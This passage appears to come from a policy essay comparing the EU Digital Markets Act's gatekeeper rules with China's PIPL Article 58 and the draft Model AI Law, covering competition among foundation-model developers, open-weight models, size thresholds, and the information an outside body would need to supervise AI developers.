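The DMA, adopted in 2022, begins with a list of ten "core platform services", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the Digital Markets Act on the Rocks*, a blog post, gives the features that led legislators to choose them, among them extreme economies of scale, strong network effects and users who find it hard to leave. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

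- It had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same core service in at least three member states.
- That service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

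A company can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, after a market investigation.

Gatekeepers may not combine personal data from different services without the user's consent, or rank their own products above rivals' products. A gatekeeper that runs a search engine must also share search data with competing search engines on fair terms. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. These duties protect other businesses and users from the gatekeeper, but none requires Google to check whether the shops in its search results obey the law.

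### Yin Yuhan's "quasi-regulator"

The policing sense is older in legal theory. Yin Yuhan takes it from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who wrote in 1986 about intermediaries such as law firms and securities brokers. A fraudster often needs their services to enter a market, so their refusal can prevent the fraud. On this theory, the law should make an intermediary a gatekeeper if the misconduct is serious, the intermediary can and will prevent it, private incentives to do so are too weak, and the law can get it to do so at reasonable cost.

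Yin argues that Article 58 makes a large platform a "quasi-regulator" of this kind, not a "quasi-monopolist", for three reasons. First, the original version of the article, from April 2021, already contained the duty to cut off serious violators, and Yin reads the later additions as ways to help platforms do that job. Second, Articles 22 and 23 of the PIPL let any handler share data with consent, which counts against some scholars' proposal to use Article 58 to stop very large platforms from sharing data with their affiliates even when users agree. Third, China has not decided whether to adopt DMA-style rules against digital monopolies, and Yin thinks a privacy article should not settle that question indirectly.

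This argument is persuasive about competition law, but it is a weaker reason to read all four duties as policing duties, because a law can regulate a company's own data handling without treating the company as a monopolist. The CAC's August 2026 draft, for example, covers large handlers that run no platform.

Other Chinese scholars read Article 58 more broadly. Zhou Hanhua, cited by Yin, considers it only half a gatekeeper clause if it leaves out platforms' abuse of data. Cheng Xiao, whom Yin also cites, argued in 2021 that platforms developing face recognition or AI should accept outside ethical supervision of that work. Article 43 of the draft Model AI Law later proposed similar supervision of foundation models by an outside body. Version 1.0 of the draft gives no source for the idea, so any link to Cheng is a guess.

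The link between Article 58 and the DMA is also looser than the shared word "gatekeeper" suggests. According to Yin, the legislative official Yang Heqing acknowledges in a commentary that the PIPL's special treatment of large platforms resembles the DMA and its sister law, the Digital Services Act. But Yang presents the extra duties on personal information as China's own invention.

### Both meanings in Article 43

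Article 43 of the Model AI Law combines the two roles. In DigiChina's translation of version 1.0, item 3 forbids foundation-model developers from abusing a dominant market position, and item 5 requires them to act against other developers and providers that severely violate the law.

Yin's argument from the PIPL's purpose does not apply to a general AI law, which can reasonably deal with competition as well as safety. Even so, item 3 differs greatly from a DMA for models because it applies only to a developer that already dominates a market, and a regulator would have to prove that dominance. The DMA uses thresholds largely so that regulators don't have to prove dominance.

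The item does change who can enforce the ban. The draft's general fines apply to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so they cover Article 43 but not the general ban on monopolistic practices in Article 14. A new AI regulator could therefore fine a dominant developer for conduct that China's competition authority can already punish. Yin's worry about making competition policy through another law seems more justified here than for Article 58.

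The two roles can also conflict. Cutting off a customer works best when the customer has nowhere else to go, which is also when the developer has the most market power. Suppose a developer sells its own loan-advice app and supplies its model to a competing app. It could cut off the competitor and cite a severe violation of the law. Article 43 does not specify who decides whether a violation is severe, and it gives the competitor no right of appeal. The competitor's main protection would be the ban on abusing dominance, which applies only if the developer is dominant.

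### Generative AI under the DMA

Generative AI is not one of the ten core platform services listed in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). *Generative AI in Check*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post, sets out three ways the DMA could still apply to it.

The first is to add generative AI to the list. The Commission would need to conduct a market investigation of about 12 months and then propose legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council would have to approve. The earlier Wolters Kluwer post names OpenAI as the most obvious target but advises waiting for solid evidence that a few companies have captured the market.

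The Commission could also apply existing duties to AI features in services it has already designated. When Google Search puts an AI-written answer above its links, the rule against favouring one's own products in rankings may apply. But it is hard to say what a fair ranking would be when the user sees one answer instead of a list.

The remaining way is to designate AI products under an existing category. Wolters Kluwer finds that services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search do much the same job as a search engine. It doubts that chatbots are virtual assistants yet, because it takes the definition to require some effect on physical devices. That reading seems too narrow, because the definition also covers software that gives access to other services, as a chatbot appears to do when it books a hotel through another company's service. Designating cloud companies would cover the computing power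 that model developers rent, but Wolters Kluwer notes that no DMA duty is tailored to that market.

In 2025 and 2026 the Commission worked within the DMA's existing list of services. In November 2025 it opened market investigations into whether to designate the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, although neither met the thresholds. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features used by its Gemini AI to competitors, and whether chatbot providers can obtain Google's search data. A company that only trains a model and licenses it to others would fall outside the DMA, because the DMA regulates services that connect businesses with end users and training a model is not such a service.

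### Two Chinese alternatives from competition law

Chinese competition scholars have proposed ways to address model developers' market power without relying on Article 58. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, an article on competition among general-purpose models, Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (陈兵、董思琰, 2025) divide the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. They find plenty of competition in applications, much of it between near-identical products, and a greater risk of monopoly in the other two layers. For example, a company that controls a leading model could overcharge app makers for access or make them promise not to use a rival's model.

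China's Anti-Monopoly Law usually requires the authority to define a market and show that a company dominates it. Chen and Dong think this approach works poorly for companies whose advantage comes from combining chips, data, models and apps. Merger control has a similar gap. Whether companies must notify a merger depends on their turnover, and a developer that gives its model away may have little turnover.

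Chen and Dong propose preventive rules. The authority would study the market before anyone complained, and merger reviews would consider control over data and computing power. They acknowledge drawing on the DMA for the idea of listing core services instead of defining markets, and on Britain for investigations that identify companies with entrenched power in digital markets. The Model AI Law does not state its borrowing from the DMA.

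They would not force every developer to open its model, because a general obligation would remove the reason to invest. But they argue that a company whose model had become a basic tool across the economy should accept some duties to share data or release the model. As a warning, they cite the American telephone company AT&T. The budget of its research arm, Bell Labs, fell sharply after the authorities broke up the company in 1984.

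Wang Lei (王磊, 2026), in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管*, prefers that regulators and large technology companies share the work of regulation. The article attributes generative AI's monopoly risk to the companies' control of data, computing power and skilled staff. It cites figures for early 2026 that put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at more than 60% of the world cloud market.

Each large company would set up an internal antitrust committee. For models, the committee would write standard terms of access, avoid conditions that exclude customers by region or size, and hear their complaints. The authority would supervise from outside, first sending a reminder letter, then holding a formal interview, and then opening an investigation and imposing penalties. It could also order a company to share necessary data with competitors on fair terms, and let companies test new products under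 supervision.

In effect, Wang Lei asks the company to be a quasi-regulator of its own market power, arguing that companies know their products better and notice problems sooner. But Wang Lei also calls large technology companies the only source of the risk, which makes them an odd choice for the first line of control. An internal committee would have to tell its own employer that a profitable licence term was unlawful. Article 58 at least requires its oversight body to have mostly outside members, while Wang Lei sets no such requirement for the committee.

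### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Suppose a company sells a service that uses a foundation model to write messages impersonating banks, and thousands of people lose money. At first, the company generates every message through an account on the developer's servers. If the developer learns of the fraud from its own monitoring, a victim or the police, it can close the account, which stops the service until the company finds another model.

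This is close to what Kraakman had in mind, with two complications. First, other developers may offer a model that is nearly as good, so a refusal by one may cause only a short delay. A shared list of banned customers would help, but it would also let competitors jointly exclude a business. Second, the developer can discover misuse on its own only if it examines what customers send. Where it processes personal data on a customer's behalf, the PIPL limits it to the purposes agreed with that customer, so the contract would have to allow the monitoring.

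Now suppose the fraudster downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on its own or rented computers. The gatekeeper in the policing sense is then someone other than the developer. The developer sees no messages and has no account to close. It can withdraw the licence, sue, or refuse further help, but the copy keeps working. If the computers are rented, the cloud company could still shut the service down. An app store could remove the app, and Article 58 might require it to if the fraud involved seriously unlawful handling of personal data.

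A developer of open weights has its greatest influence before release, when it can choose the training data, test the model for dangerous abilities and decide whether to publish it. Of the duties in Article 43, risk management and outside supervision of research still make sense for such a developer, but the duty to stop service barely applies, because the developer has almost no service to stop.

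Version 1.0 made no allowance for this. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Qiheng Chen objected to the cost of compliance and argued that open-source models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant companies that keep their best models private. Treating every developer as a gatekeeper with policing duties could therefore strengthen the few that are gatekeepers because of their market power. Chen and Dong describe an opposite danger, that a company may attract developers with an open model and close its ecosystem once it dominates. Publishing the weights limits that strategy somewhat, because users can keep the version they have even if later ones are closed.

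In response, later versions of the Model AI Law treated open source more favourably. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported that version 2.0 added details on open-source AI, presumably including the lighter liability that Zhou Hui mentioned. Version 3.0 includes incentives for open source and provisions on its governance, according to Zhou and colleagues. In April 2025, MLex reported that an updated academic proposal, probably version 3.0, would clarify when developers may use copyrighted works to train open-source foundation models.

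These changes address Qiheng Chen's point about cost, but they do not give anyone a way to stop misuse of a downloaded model. The rival Scholars' Draft addresses this more directly by exempting open-source models from shared liability for customers' violations. That is reasonable where the provider could not have prevented the violation, though it also removes one reason for providers to be careful before release.

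Any exemption for open models needs a definition of "open". Kazeeva criticises the EU's AI Act for exempting systems under free and open-source licences without defining those licences precisely. Meta's Llama 3.1 is hard to classify because anyone can download the weights, but, as Wang Lei points out, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. Meta gave up technical control over the copies but can still legally exclude its largest competitors. It might deserve an exemption from the cut-off duty, which it cannot perform, and still need scrutiny under competition law.

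### Are user numbers a sensible trigger?

Yin explains that Article 58 considers size because a company with many users and many lines of business probably handles personal data on a large scale, which raises the chance of large-scale violations. A high threshold also keeps the number of quasi-regulators small enough for the authorities to guide them, and spares small companies the cost.

The same reasoning works for some harms from AI. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will probably do more harm with 10 million users than with 10,000. But a model acquires its abilities in training, when it has no public users. Someone could steal it before release, or the developer could use it internally in ways that cause harm. A small group could also use a little-known model to plan an attack. A threshold of 10 million monthly users would bring in the outside supervisors after the developer had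 made the most important decisions.

Counting users is also difficult. Many people use a model through other companies' apps, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many copies are running. Yin suggests adjusting platforms' user counts for how often and how long people use an app, and counting business users by their calls to the platform's interface and the data they collect. The same method could measure the use of a hosted model reasonably well, but it would miss downloaded copies.

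Computing power is the usual alternative. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate a model's total before training starts. But the link between computing power and ability keeps changing. Chen and Dong credit the Chinese developer DeepSeek with large cuts in training costs through better design and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A fixed limit could soon miss capable models trained with less computation.

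The Scholars' Draft combines computing power, parameters and scale of use, but does not specify whether a model must meet all three criteria. If so, the draft would have the same timing problem as a user threshold. A better arrangement would attach different triggers to different duties. Computing power or test results could determine which providers need outside supervision during training, and user numbers could determine which must publish reports on complaints and on the customers they have cut off.

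### What would an outside body need to see?

Supervising personal data mostly means examining policies, records and complaints. To supervise model development, an oversight body would also need access to models before release, safety test results, training records and the company's internal incident logs. It would need staff who could run their own tests, and the computers to run them on. Zhou Hui lists a shortage of computing power for testing among the problems that foundation-model platforms face, so outsiders would be unlikely to manage without help. Version 1.0 doesn't give its oversight body a right to any of this.

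Access to internal records matters because the developer decides what to publish. Suppose a developer reports that it watches its models closely and that the risk of serious harm is low, but leaves out several incidents that its monitoring caught late or missed. Supervisors who could read only the public report would have little reason to doubt it. If they also had the incident logs, they could compare the report with what had happened inside the company.
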